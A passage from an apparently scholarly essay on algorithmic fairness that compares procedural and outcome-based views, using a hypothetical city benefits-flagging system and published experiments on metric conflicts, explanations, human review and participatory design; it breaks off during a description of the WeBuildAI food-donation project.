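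*Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* raises a deeper objection to putting outcomes first. It shares Waldron's view that fair procedures treat people as responsible agents, and adds that they express the idea that citizens are equals. A trial without the presumption of innocence would be wrong even if the defendant would have been convicted anyway. The article accepts that cost or delay might sometimes justify a less demanding procedure.

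Relational accounts make a similar point about respect. An instrumentalist could account for this by counting disrespect as a harm. If the harm is only the applicant's hurt feelings, the city could avoid it by hiding the insult. But if disrespect counts even when she never learns of it, the instrumentalist has conceded that how the city treats her matters apart from any further result. The instrumentalist can still insist that an undiscovered insult wrongs no one if the procedure works well. This is consistent, but many people will find it harder to believe than the claim it is meant to defend.

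### Who sets the costs

The city set its threshold at 0.6 by valuing the harm of a false alarm at $1,500. If the benefits office counted only $250 of wasted staff time, the threshold would fall to 0.2. If claimants put the harm at $4,000, it would rise to 0.8. Each threshold maximizes total value under the estimate used to set it. A city that announces 0.6 without making an estimate has still put a price on a family's missed rent, perhaps without realizing it.

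*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) warns that such values are often hidden in technical details. It proposes asking both decision-makers and decision subjects for their values, then scoring each rule separately on its usefulness to the institution and its fairness to the people affected. Separate scores show the conflict but don't resolve it. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) gives a mathematical result for finding the best rule at any required level of fairness, from none to full, but someone still has to choose the level.

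*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking stakeholders for their preferences about outcomes first, then searching for the policy that best satisfies them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* shows what this could involve by simulating a city with $10,000 for free rides to court. Black residents in the simulation live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The most efficient policy gets 730 additional people to court and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides gets 710 additional people to court.

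When the researchers gave 144 Americans a choice of this kind, only 19% chose the most efficient policy. The most common choice was to match the make-up of the population, and many people wanted some other balance. A consequentialist can include these preferences in the total, but must first decide whose to include and how to combine them. The researchers say that identifying the right stakeholders is difficult.

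An instrumentalist might answer that some set of costs is correct, and that the city should use whichever method is most likely to find it. But there is no agreed set of correct costs to check the method against. If people accept the costs because of how the city chose them, the procedure is part of what justifies them.

### Reasons to keep explanations, appeals and participation

The outcome view can still justify many procedures. Appeals, for example, can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the city's data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes risk in every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They could detect this because the survey participants had also taken blood tests. The city has no equivalent test, since its labels are its own investigators' conclusions. A successful appeal gives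 the city independent evidence that a label is wrong, although appeals won't reveal ineligible claims that the city missed.

Instrumentalists should be more selective about explanations. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people benefit more from understanding why a decision is correct than from seeing how an algorithm works. A letter that states the income limit and the income on file would let an applicant notice that the file still includes pay from a job she lost in March, while a list of the model's weights might not.

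Participation can also improve results, and the city needs claimants' help to estimate how much a false alarm harms them. But an instrumentalist supports all these safeguards only for their effect on results. If random checks corrected more wrong flags than hearings for the same money, the city should hold fewer hearings and do more checks. An applicant who wanted to be heard could then object only that the city had got its calculations wrong.

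## Whether a fair process leads to fair outcomes

A fair process can lead to a fair outcome, or fail to, only if people can judge the outcome's fairness independently of the process. Similarly, an applicant who wants to show that the city miscalculated needs some idea of the right result. Instrumentalists assume that people can make this independent judgment, while believers in pure procedural justice think there is no separate standard for a fair outcome. A common reason for taking the second view is that the statistical measures of a fair outcome conflict.

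### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the city redesigns its system so that, in both groups, it catches half of the ineligible applicants and half of its flags are correct:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 40 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 10 |
| Eligible applicants | 60 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% (20 of 60) | 12.5% (10 of 80) |

The groups are now equal on two measures, but an eligible applicant in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. This follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is ineligible, TPR the true positive rate and PPV the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value). Correct flags make up *p* × TPR of the group, and each comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the eligible share, 1 − *p*, gives the false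 positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly), their false positive rates can match only if the predicted outcome is equally common in both groups or the system makes no wrong flags. Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a closely related result in 2016.

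Greater accuracy makes the conflict less harmful but doesn't remove it. If the city caught 90% of ineligible applicants and 90% of its flags were correct, the false positive rates would be 6.7% in group A and 2.5% in group B. The gap would shrink from about 21 percentage points to about 4, but group A's rate would still be 2.67 times group B's.

A process can also treat two groups alike and still produce unequal outcomes. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* describes a hypothetical court that convicts 75% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones, whether they are men or women. Of the 6,000 male defendants, 2,000 are guilty; of the 4,000 female defendants, 500 are. As a result, about 79% of the convicted men are guilty, but only about 52% of the convicted women are.

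So nobody can reasonably demand that a system satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Some outcomes can still be fairer than others, just as some flats are better than others even though cheap rent and a short commute often conflict. Two measures might conflict because both matter and someone has to weigh them, or because one is the wrong measure.

### The case for a single measure

Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that a procedure treats groups equally if its predictions are equally reliable for each group, and that unequal error rates are a separate matter of distributive justice. He also worries that if the fairness measures were equally valid, companies would go "fairness shopping" and pick whichever suited their business.

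Hinsch's main argument is that the false positive rate describes people already known to be eligible, and a city that knew an applicant was eligible wouldn't need to score her. He thinks the city should instead estimate the risk of a mistake from everything it knows about her, including that the system flagged her. In the city's original system, that risk is 17% in group A and 35% in group B, so the system fails his test even though it satisfies equalized odds.

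An eligible applicant may know that she is eligible, however, and given what she knows, her risk of being flagged is the false positive rate. Hinsch considers a similar case, an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb, and replies that security staff can't always be required to act on what passengers know about themselves. That is true of staff dealing with one passenger, but it doesn't justify ignoring the false positive rate when designing the system. The city can know that its redesigned system would flag a third of the eligible people in group A without knowing which applicants are eligible.

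A system can also equalize predictive values by making more mistakes. If the city's original system flagged ten more eligible people in group A, 30 of its 46 flags there would be correct, or 65%, the same share as in group B. The change would help nobody and would leave ten more families without money. Hinsch also requires predictions to be reasonably reliable, but 65% might be enough. The obvious objection to the change is to its outcome, so people evidently can recognize some outcomes as worse without deciding which measure is best.

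### A proof about imperfect procedures

*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* assumes that there is a fact about what each person deserves, even if no procedure can discover it reliably. For example, an innocent defendant deserves acquittal whatever the evidence. The paper calls a procedure fair between groups if people who deserve the same treatment have the same chance of getting it, regardless of their other traits. It proves that almost no procedure can be fair in this sense to every possible group.

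The proof is short. Suppose the city's system always makes the same decision about the same file:

1. Some set of facts then determines whether the city flags a person. Here it is a score above 0.6.
2. Divide the applicants into those who score above 0.6 and those who don't.
3. Every eligible applicant in the high-scoring group gets a flag, and no eligible applicant in the other group does.
4. A high score is not the same thing as being ineligible, so the paper counts it as a morally arbitrary trait.
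5. People who deserve the same treatment therefore have different chances of getting it because of an arbitrary trait.

In the original system, the 14 eligible applicants with high scores were certain to be flagged, and the other 126 eligible applicants were certain not to be. The argument fails only if the procedure is perfect, treats everyone identically or involves chance. Assigning the city's 59 flags by lottery would give all 200 applicants the same risk of being flagged, but it would flag about 41 eligible applicants instead of 14, and about 18 ineligible applicants instead of 45.

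A natural objection is that a high score isn't arbitrary, since people with high scores are more likely to be ineligible. The paper answers that sex may also be correlated with what people deserve, yet most people would still object to deciding by sex. This is a fair challenge, but it has plausible answers, such as that sex, unlike a score above 0.6, has historically been used to exclude people.

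The paper calls for a theory of this kind. Its proof leaves the city free to equalize error rates between groups A and B, or between any short list of groups, but shows that a theory of who deserves benefits can't also determine which groups belong on the list. The paper mentions the alternative of giving up fairness between groups and minimizing the number of undeserved results.

### Which of Rawls's kinds fits

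The proof assumes that people deserve certain results before anyone decides, so it does not cover pure procedural justice. *Fair equality of chances* makes the same assumption and proposes that, under imperfect procedures, people with equal claims should have equal expectations whatever their group. Under certain conditions, this principle requires equalized odds if the true facts about a person justify treating her differently, and equal predictive values if the decision itself does. The conflict between these two measures is then partly a moral disagreement about what justifies unequal treatment, which people could try to resolve by argument.

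*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, also treats automated decisions as imperfect and proposes two tests. The first measures how far individuals' results are from the ideal, and the second checks whether the deviations fall unfairly on some groups. Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group. Most grades are right, but all the mistakes hurt the same group. A bank clerk who grants loans by tossing a coin has the opposite fault, since he favours no group but ignores everything that could justify a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between comparative and non-comparative complaints.

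On the other side, *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* appeals to pure procedural justice, and Daniels and Sabin's approach to health care rationing is broadly similar. The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues, based on research on algorithmic fairness, that this approach needs amending.

If new evidence could show that a decision was wrong even though everyone followed the rules, the process is a case of imperfect procedural justice. Decisions about eligibility and guilt are of this kind, since an old payslip could show that a benefit claim was wrongly decided and DNA evidence could do the same for a conviction. So are most medical diagnoses. A fair raffle is pure procedural justice because no evidence could show that the wrong person won. Drawing lots between two equally qualified applicants for one training place is close to this.

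Many systems, including the city's, contain both kinds of decision, because eligibility is a fact but there may be no single correct threshold. A fair process could reasonably choose among the defensible thresholds, but it couldn't justify every threshold. People can reject some results, such as flagging every eligible family to catch one more ineligible claim, even if they disagree about which threshold is best. Disagreement about the standard is also not enough to make a case one of pure procedural justice. A trial is still an imperfect procedure when people disagree about who committed the crime.

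Even if most of these decisions are cases of imperfect procedural justice, where an independent standard defines the right outcome, someone may have to examine the process because she can't see the outcomes. The city, for example, doesn't know which of the applicants it left alone were ineligible. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) raises the possibility that if we need to know only what outcomes a procedure leads to, we can measure them and skip the procedure. It links this idea to Rawls, but the idea fits only his cake and trial examples, which have an independent standard.

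### When a fair process narrows the gap

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the connection between fair processes and fair outcomes by changing the data and the model separately, using six real datasets and one artificial one. They scored the process with their earlier test of feature attributions, where a result close to 1 means consistent reasons, and the outcome with the demographic parity gap.

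The researchers needed "unbiased" data, in which group membership carries no information about the right answer. For the real datasets, they used software that re-encodes each person's features to hide the protected attribute. During training, they penalized differences between the attributions of similar people to get models with a fair process, and rewarded those differences to get models with an unfair one. A model can't treat groups differently if its data contain no trace of them, so for the unfair models they added a group label to the re-encoded data, either the real one or one assigned at random.

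| Data | Model's process | Outcome gap, lowest to highest | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Fair | 0.002 to 0.053 | 0.01 |
| Biased | Fair | 0.004 to 0.261 | 0.10 |
| Unbiased | Unfair | 0.124 to 0.466 | 0.33 |
| Biased | Unfair | 0.146 to 0.342 | 0.23 |

The small gaps in the first row are almost guaranteed, because neither the data nor the model contained anything that could separate the groups. The second row shows that a fair process in this sense is not enough for equal outcomes. The gap was small on five of the seven datasets, but large on the artificial data and on COMPAS, where the process score was nearly perfect.

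Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their general conclusion that an unfair process affects outcomes more than biased data does. They made the models unfair on purpose, and the size of the gap in outcomes depends on how unfair they made them. The unfair models even had larger average gaps on the unbiased data than on the biased data, presumably because of how they constructed each case.

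Their comparison with ordinary training is more useful to a developer. Penalizing inconsistent reasons reduced the average gap from 0.191 to 0.122 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The gap narrowed on every dataset except COMPAS. This broadly agrees with the 512 COMPAS models of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which high process fairness went with high outcome fairness, though outcome fairness could be high without it.

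### How an unfair process can equalize outcomes

Wang and colleagues also built simple models in which they set the weight on the protected attribute by hand, using data that favoured one group. With a weight of zero, the process was fair, but outcomes still differed between the groups. Adding weight in favour of the advantaged group widened this gap. Increasing the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group first narrowed the gap, sometimes almost to nothing, and then widened it again as the model overcorrected.

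Common methods for equalizing outcomes seem to do the same thing automatically. The researchers tried three, and all reduced the gap substantially. However, the process scores stayed close to zero, and they fell on COMPAS and the LSAT data, where ordinary training had produced a fairly consistent process. The attributions showed that the models had started to favour the disadvantaged group.

Whether this makes the process unfair is a moral question, and we can't settle it with the score, which counts any difference in reasons between similar people as a fault. On Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's view, some of these adjustments could correct a mistake about which cases are alike. But an adjustment that the software makes only to equalize two percentages won't necessarily help the people who suffered the injustice.

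### Equal error rates with different reasons

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, look for the same mismatch in individual credit decisions. They imagine a lender that judges men mainly by their credit scores and women mainly by their employment history. They argue that US lending law forbids this even if the lender approves men and women at the same rate.

Popoola and Sheppard matched each person with a real person in the other group who had the same recorded result and similar finances, then compared the two sets of attributions. Both sets used the same reference point, which matters when the groups' averages differ. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and her match earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. The applicant is $10,000 above her group's average, while her match is only $7,000 above the other group's average.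 Measured against the first group's average, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above, which reflects the real $2,000 difference between them. Popoola and Sheppard's other method, which compares each person with two group averages, lacks this safeguard.

They then sorted the pairs by whether the model made the same decision and whether it used similar reasons. They were most interested in pairs with the same decision but different reasons, which standard outcome measures can't detect. On the German credit data, about 90% of people fell into this category under three methods designed to equalize error rates. But those methods left error-rate gaps of 18 to 34 percentage points, so their outcomes weren't fair.

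US mortgage records from 2024 provide a better test. With ordinary training and two of the outcome-based methods, error rates for white and non-white applicants differed by only about half a percentage point, but between 51% and 53% of people received the same decision as their match for different reasons. When Popoola and Sheppard trained a model with a penalty for inconsistent reasons, that share fell to 1%, and the gap in error rates was still under one percentage point.

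These percentages should be read with caution because the matching covers only financial features, so two matched people can differ in many other ways. Even a model that applies the same formula to everyone could produce different attributions for the two. This probably explains part of why ordinary training still put 39% of people in the suspicious category on artificial data, where only financial features determined the right answer and those features were unrelated to group. The mortgage models were also almost perfectly accurate, which suggests that some feature may have revealed the lender's decision.

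Popoola and Sheppard suggest that consistent reasoning may be the more basic goal, with fair outcomes following from it. Their evidence is a model trained on the German data with the penalty for inconsistent reasons and no constraint on outcomes. Its gap in error rates was exactly zero, and its F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, was 0.8235. But a model that approved everyone would also have a gap of zero, and it would get the same F1 score if 70% of applicants were good risks, as they are in that dataset. The model may therefore have achieved equality by no longer distinguishing between applicants.

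The narrower conclusion, that equal error rates don't guarantee similar reasons, is much safer. In their work on group counterfactual explanation, Popoola and Sheppard compared outcome and process fairness across 140 trained models. The outcome gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the process measure. The two were moderately correlated on the German data and essentially uncorrelated on the Adult data. On COMPAS, several methods had identical outcome gaps but process measures that differed more than fivefold.

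*MESD* (2026), which examines groups defined by more than one attribute, gives a practical reason to care about process as well as outcomes. If a credit model rewards one group mainly for income and penalizes another mainly for debt, people in the two groups learn different lessons about how to get a loan. That could affect their later chances of getting one, even if approval rates are equal today.

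### Bias from the data and bias from the model

Wang and colleagues suggest attributing an unequal outcome to the data if the model's process is fair, and to the model if the data are unbiased. This is a sensible start, but they call data biased when one group has favourable labels more often, and such a difference can be real. In the city, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are ineligible, so even a perfect system would have a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. The original system has a gap of 13 points, but this smaller gap doesn't make it fairer than a perfect system.

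The difference can also come from bad records. Suppose the original system flagged ten people in group A who were eligible, but harsh investigators recorded them as ineligible. The recorded false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but group A actually has 70 eligible applicants and the system flagged 16 of them, or 23%. The usual measures wouldn't reveal this error, because they use the same records.

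Missing records cause a related problem. Popoola and Sheppard point out that lenders have repayment records only for the people they approve. Similarly, the city learns most about the people it investigates.

Each source calls for a different remedy. If the model adds a difference that isn't in the data, the developers can retrain it. If the records are wrong, someone has to check the cases again. If the groups really differ, perhaps because one has less stable work, a more consistent model won't change that. The city would have to decide whether to make allowances for the difference, and someone would have to deal with its causes.

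### What would settle the question for one system

The city could run an experiment to find out whether a fairer process leads to fairer outcomes in its own case. It would first agree with claimants on a standard, for example that the system should wrongly flag no more than 10% of eligible applicants in either group. It would then randomly assign new applicants to the present process or to one that drops address changes as a factor and offers a hearing before payments stop.

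To avoid relying on its old records, the city would take a random sample from each process, including people whom neither the model nor an official had flagged. Investigators who hadn't seen the scores would check these cases thoroughly while payments continued. With about 125 eligible people from each group in each process, the city would detect a difference as large as 10% versus 23% about four times out of five.

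If the new process met the standard and the present one didn't, a fairer process would have led to a fairer outcome in this system. If both processes wrongly flagged 23% of eligible people in group A and 10% in group B, the city would have to look for the cause in something both processes share, such as the labels. If the city and the claimants couldn't agree on a standard, they could still use the experiment to measure how many eligible families each process harms, but not to decide how much harm to accept.

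## What makes people judge an automated decision fair

If the city and its claimants can't agree on what outcome is fair, the city could still ask people whether its process seems fair. Researchers have asked this about other automated systems in many experiments. Instrumentalists expect people's answers to depend on the results they get. Relational theorists expect reasons, respect and a chance to be heard to matter too, even to people who lose. Even if people do care about the process, it is an open question whether their approval is evidence that it is fair.

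### Dividing food with an algorithm

Lee and colleagues gave 71 people, in 23 groups, a real division problem. Each group had to share out snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, and people kept what they received. They assigned points to the items to show how much they wanted them, and software from the fair-division website Spliddit allocated the items. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the fairness of their own share and of the whole group's result at three stages:

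1. after seeing only the allocation;
2. after reading how the algorithm worked and seeing a table of everyone's points and items;
3. after trying other allocations on screen and discussing them as a group, with the power to change the result.

The researchers report averages separately for people who were satisfied at the start and people who were less satisfied. Combining the two gives these figures:

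| Stage | Own share | Whole group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation only | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| Explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| Discussion and control | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The explanation changed the averages very little because it moved people in opposite directions. Those who had been satisfied with their own share lowered their rating from 6.50 to 5.89, and the others raised theirs from 3.56 to 4.04. In interviews, some people said they had been content until they saw how little someone else got. One woman had wondered whether the other person gave her so many items because of her sex, and then saw in the table that he hadn't wanted them. Some of this change may be regression to the mean, since people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time.

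Lee and colleagues conclude that explaining the algorithm's rules did not by itself make the results seem fairer. They base this on the interviews, because they didn't survey people between the explanation of the rules and the table.

Regression to the mean can't explain why both sets of people raised their ratings in the third stage. Yet only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed anything. Seventeen participants said they had looked for a better allocation and concluded there wasn't one. Others learned why people wanted particular items, such as a snack for a flight.

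Participants at this stage had both a conversation and the power to change the result, so their effects can't be separated. The conversation may have accounted for much of the effect, since in the classic research on courts, a chance to present one's case mattered more than control over the decision. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so some people may simply have got used to the result.

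### What people think after they lose

Participants in that experiment had little at stake. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used a result that mattered more to their participants. They told 579 US crowd workers that the platform they worked on was testing an algorithm for awarding a qualification that opens up better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an ID and received a pass or a fail, which was assigned at random.

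Before that, the workers read about the algorithm. Half saw almost equal error rates for different groups, and half saw very unequal ones, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers also varied four facts about the procedure: whether the organization published details of the algorithm, who had built it, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, and whether staff considered each case afterwards.

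Failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.41. None of the four facts about the procedure had a clear effect on its own, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Review by staff, for example, raised the rating by 0.09 points, with a margin of error from about −0.13 to 0.31. Staff review may therefore have a small benefit, but not enough to make up for failing.

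People may rate an algorithm lower after it fails them because a fail can be evidence about the process, and not only out of self-interest. A worker who knows her work is good has some reason to think an algorithm that fails her makes mistakes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did.

The procedure did affect how workers reacted to bias. Unequal error rates lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm by about one point more when an outside company had built it than when an in-house team had. The drop was also about half a point larger when the organization published details. This second result is fragile, because the researchers tested ten combinations of this kind and it only just reached statistical significance.

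Actual outcomes also mattered most in a field experiment at a German university. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied 329 students in 39 courses who were waiting to hear which topic they would present or work on. The same simple algorithm allocated the topics in every course, but some lecturers said they had done it themselves and others said an AI had. Some also told their students that the process was fair. Average fairness ratings in the four conditions ranged only from 3.66 to 3.79 on a five-point scale. The data were about five times more likely if the AI label made no difference than if it did, and the same was true of the assurance of fairness. Ratings of fairness, trust and satisfaction were strongly associated with how favourable students considered their own topic.

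That association is hard to interpret because students rated their topics after the allocation, and someone who was annoyed by the process may have thought worse of her topic because of it. The same research group avoided this problem by assigning results at random in an earlier online experiment, *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025). In it, 929 people in Germany imagined four AI decisions, which allocated tasks at work, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and got what they wanted in half of the cases. Some received no explanation, some a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and some a technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

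Whether people got what they wanted was again the strongest influence on how fair they thought the decision was and whether they would accept it. People also thought AI decisions were fairer for tasks they saw as mechanical than for those they saw as human. The type of explanation made no overall difference. Earlier work on human decisions had led the researchers to expect that explanations would matter more to people who didn't get what they wanted, but they found strong evidence against this too. Their main statistics measure how strong the evidence for an effect is, not how large the effect is, so a very large figure for outcomes doesn't mean that only outcomes mattered.

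### A reason for the refusal

In the last three experiments, nobody learned the reasons for their own result. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this kind of explanation in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, with 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a graduate who had applied for a master's programme. Either an official had signed the decision letter, or the letter stated that the decision was fully automated.

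The letters gave one of five kinds of reason. When the mother didn't get a place, for instance, her letter might say:

- nothing about why;
- only that the office follows the applicable regulations;
- that places depend on the capacity of the centres parents choose;
- that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres farther away;
- that the centres she chose had no free places.

The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave none:

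| Reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| What caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Individual reasons raised ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones. With the other letters, people rated human decisions at least 0.47 points higher than automated ones. With individual reasons, the gap fell to about 0.2, and in the university case it almost disappeared. An automated decision with a specific cause scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason. An office that worries about how people will react to automation should probably start by giving individual reasons in its letters.

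These are large effects for a sentence or two of explanation, but they don't show that people value reasons apart from results. When the mother learns that there were no free places, she also learns that the office had nothing to give her, which makes the result itself look more justified. Henning and Langenbach asked separately about the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment, but combined the two answers because they were so closely correlated (0.88). The participants were also judging letters to strangers.

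### People's views of human control

One way to stop results from influencing the answers is to leave them out. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 US crowd workers to rate procedures for deploying police, admitting pupils to a school and deciding where refugees should live, without saying how any case turned out. The average ratings, again out of seven, were:

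| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who always does a separate analysis alongside the computer's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the computer | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The computer alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People evidently have preferences about procedures before they know who wins. They preferred the human and computer together partly because they expected that combination to be more accurate, as an instrumentalist would predict. But expected accuracy did not explain why they liked the computer alone less than the human alone. Something else about a decision without a human bothered them, though not very much, since the computer alone still scored above the middle of the scale.

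Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) found smaller differences in a study of energy policy, *With AI through the energy crisis?*. They asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines, a decision that politicians made either alone or with help from AI. Respondents rated politicians alone slightly higher on whether citizens' views count, but there was no detectable difference on whether the procedure was fair and transparent or whether the results would be good. Describing energy supply as a security threat didn't clearly change these results. The researchers also cite a German survey in which only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. General opinions about AI may therefore be a poor guide to what people think of a particular procedure in which politicians still decide.

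Martin and Waldman's participants objected to decisions made on bad grounds even when the result was good. According to Lünich and colleagues, Martin and Waldman also found that people think a decision less legitimate if it relies on general data from the internet instead of data collected for the purpose. The finding about data is some of the best evidence that people object to more than bad results, although they may also expect poor data to cause more mistakes.

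### Why the experiments disagree

The process mattered most in the experiments where people judged somebody else's case or didn't know the result. When people knew their own result, it tended to outweigh everything else. This could mean that people care about procedures only until they have something at stake, or it could be partly an effect of how the experiments were designed. Everyone who read about the mother's daycare application read the same refusal, so only the letter could change their ratings. In the online experiment with four AI decisions, people got both favorable and unfavorable decisions within a few minutes, which made the results very noticeable.

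The changes to the process also differed greatly in strength. Workers who read that staff would consider each case didn't meet any staff, and may not have believed the description or remembered it when they answered. Wang, Harper and Zhu suspect that their descriptions were too weak. They also found that workers disagreed about whether human involvement was good, since some expected oversight and others expected human error. If half of the workers raise their rating and half lower it by the same amount, the average stays the same even though the change affected every worker's rating.

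Telling students that a process is fair is weaker still. By contrast, the groups dividing food could move the items around and talk to one another, and the applicants received letters about their own cases. So the null results show that a sentence about the procedure is unlikely to console somebody who has just lost, but it is too early to conclude from them that procedures don't matter.

The word "explanation" also covers different things in these studies. General information about how a system works had little or no effect in most of them. In the letters, it had a modest effect, and specific reasons had a much larger one. A page on the city's website about how the model works therefore probably won't do much to make applicants think the process is fair.

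The survey questions may also make an effect of the process harder to detect. Wang, Harper and Zhu's fairness score included whether the algorithm would lead to great hiring decisions and whether it would make mistakes. In the German courses, students who got better topics also said the decision-maker had treated them more respectfully, though everyone had gone through much the same procedure. When people rate their treatment partly by what they got, researchers can't easily use a survey to separate views of the treatment from views of the outcome.

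### Whether an empty process can seem fair

A reference to "applicable regulations" gives an applicant no useful information, since every public office is supposed to follow them. It still raised the perceived fairness of human decisions by 0.39 points, almost half as much as a specific cause did. When a human decided on the university application, it worked as well as an individual reason. An office could therefore gain some goodwill by adding a stock sentence that doesn't help applicants.

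Human involvement can have a similar effect. People rated a human who usually follows the computer about as highly as a human who decides alone, and higher than the computer on its own. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that statistical models usually predict better than people do, but their participants expected no clear difference, so many may also be wrong about accuracy. If the city hired a reviewer who made more mistakes than its model, its process could therefore seem fairer while harming more families.

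Control can mislead people as well. In the food experiment, 12 participants blamed unsatisfactory results on the points people had entered rather than the algorithm. Eleven found it hard to go against the scores on the screen. In one group, a man wanted to give his item to a woman who valued it more, and she agreed, but the group left the allocation alone after a third person pointed out that the change would lower his score. So not every group that kept its allocation was content with it. Lee and colleagues warn that such an interface could create "the illusion that an algorithm is fair". They also worry that organizations might tell people less once they notice that openness lowers ratings among those who do badly.

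This has limits. Announcing that a process was fair had no effect on the German students, and for automated decisions the empty reason worked much less well than a specific one. But none of these experiments tested a false reason that sounded specific. Such a reason might work just as well as a true one, because readers would have no way to check it.

A low rating isn't always a mistake either. The workers who were harshest about unequal error rates when the organization published details may have been reacting sensibly to a real problem, and so may the people who became less satisfied with their food once they saw that someone else had got very little.

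It seems reasonable to treat people's judgments of fairness like witness testimony, which is reliable about what the witness could see. An applicant knows whether anyone answered her letter and whether the official seemed to listen, but she can't know whether the city wrongly flags more people in her group or whether the reason the city gave her is the real one. If most applicants say that nobody listened to them, the city should take that as strong evidence of a fault in its process. Widespread satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the process is fair, since a friendly official and a plausible letter could also produce it when the process is unfair.

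### An experiment that holds results constant

To test whether people care about the process apart from its results, researchers would need to change a real process while keeping everyone's chances of a good result the same. They could pay people to transcribe recordings and promise a $20 bonus for accurate work. Software would check the transcripts and wrongly refuse some bonuses. The researchers would also check every transcript themselves to know who deserved the bonus.

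They would then randomly divide 1,200 people whom the software had refused into three equal groups:

- In the real hearing, a reviewer listens to the person, looks at her transcript again and can reverse the refusal.
- In the empty hearing, an equally friendly reviewer listens but has no power to change anything.
- Without a hearing, the person just waits for a final decision.

Each person in the first group is matched with someone in each of the other two whose work was equally accurate, and all three get the result the reviewer decides for the first person. The groups therefore receive the same number of bonuses, and the same number of deserving people miss out. They differ only in whether the hearing affected the result.

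Everyone would rate the fairness of the process after the final decision, and again after learning exactly how their review had worked. With 400 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference, if ratings varied as much as they did among Wang, Harper and Zhu's workers. Participants would have to agree in advance that some reviews might not affect the result, and at the end the researchers should pay the bonus to everyone who deserved it. It would be wrong for the city to give families waiting for rent money hearings that couldn't affect the decision.

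If the three groups gave the same ratings both times, the instrumentalists would be right about what people care about, at least when the stakes are small. If people at first rated both kinds of hearing above no hearing, but the empty one lost its advantage once they learned it couldn't change the result, then people care whether a hearing can change anything but can't tell during the hearing. That would strengthen the case for publishing how often the city's hearings lift a flag. If people still preferred the empty hearing to none after learning this, that would support Meyerson and Mackenzie's view that attentive listening has value even when it can't affect the result.

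## What participation has changed in real systems

People who help build a system might think better of it even if it goes on treating everyone as before, just as people might think better of a decision after a hearing that had no effect on it. Checking for this requires knowing who took part, what they had the power to decide, and what the system did differently as a result. Few projects have published all of this. Three that come close involved a food charity in Pittsburgh, a welfare office in Amsterdam and the US system for allocating donated kidneys.

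### Voting on who gets donated food

412 Food Rescue is a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations and often chose whoever was convenient. About 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues invited people connected with the charity to design an algorithm that would recommend recipients.

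There were 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (a couple counted as one) and six donors. Over a year, they built models of their own preferences:

1. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose who should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software then estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor.
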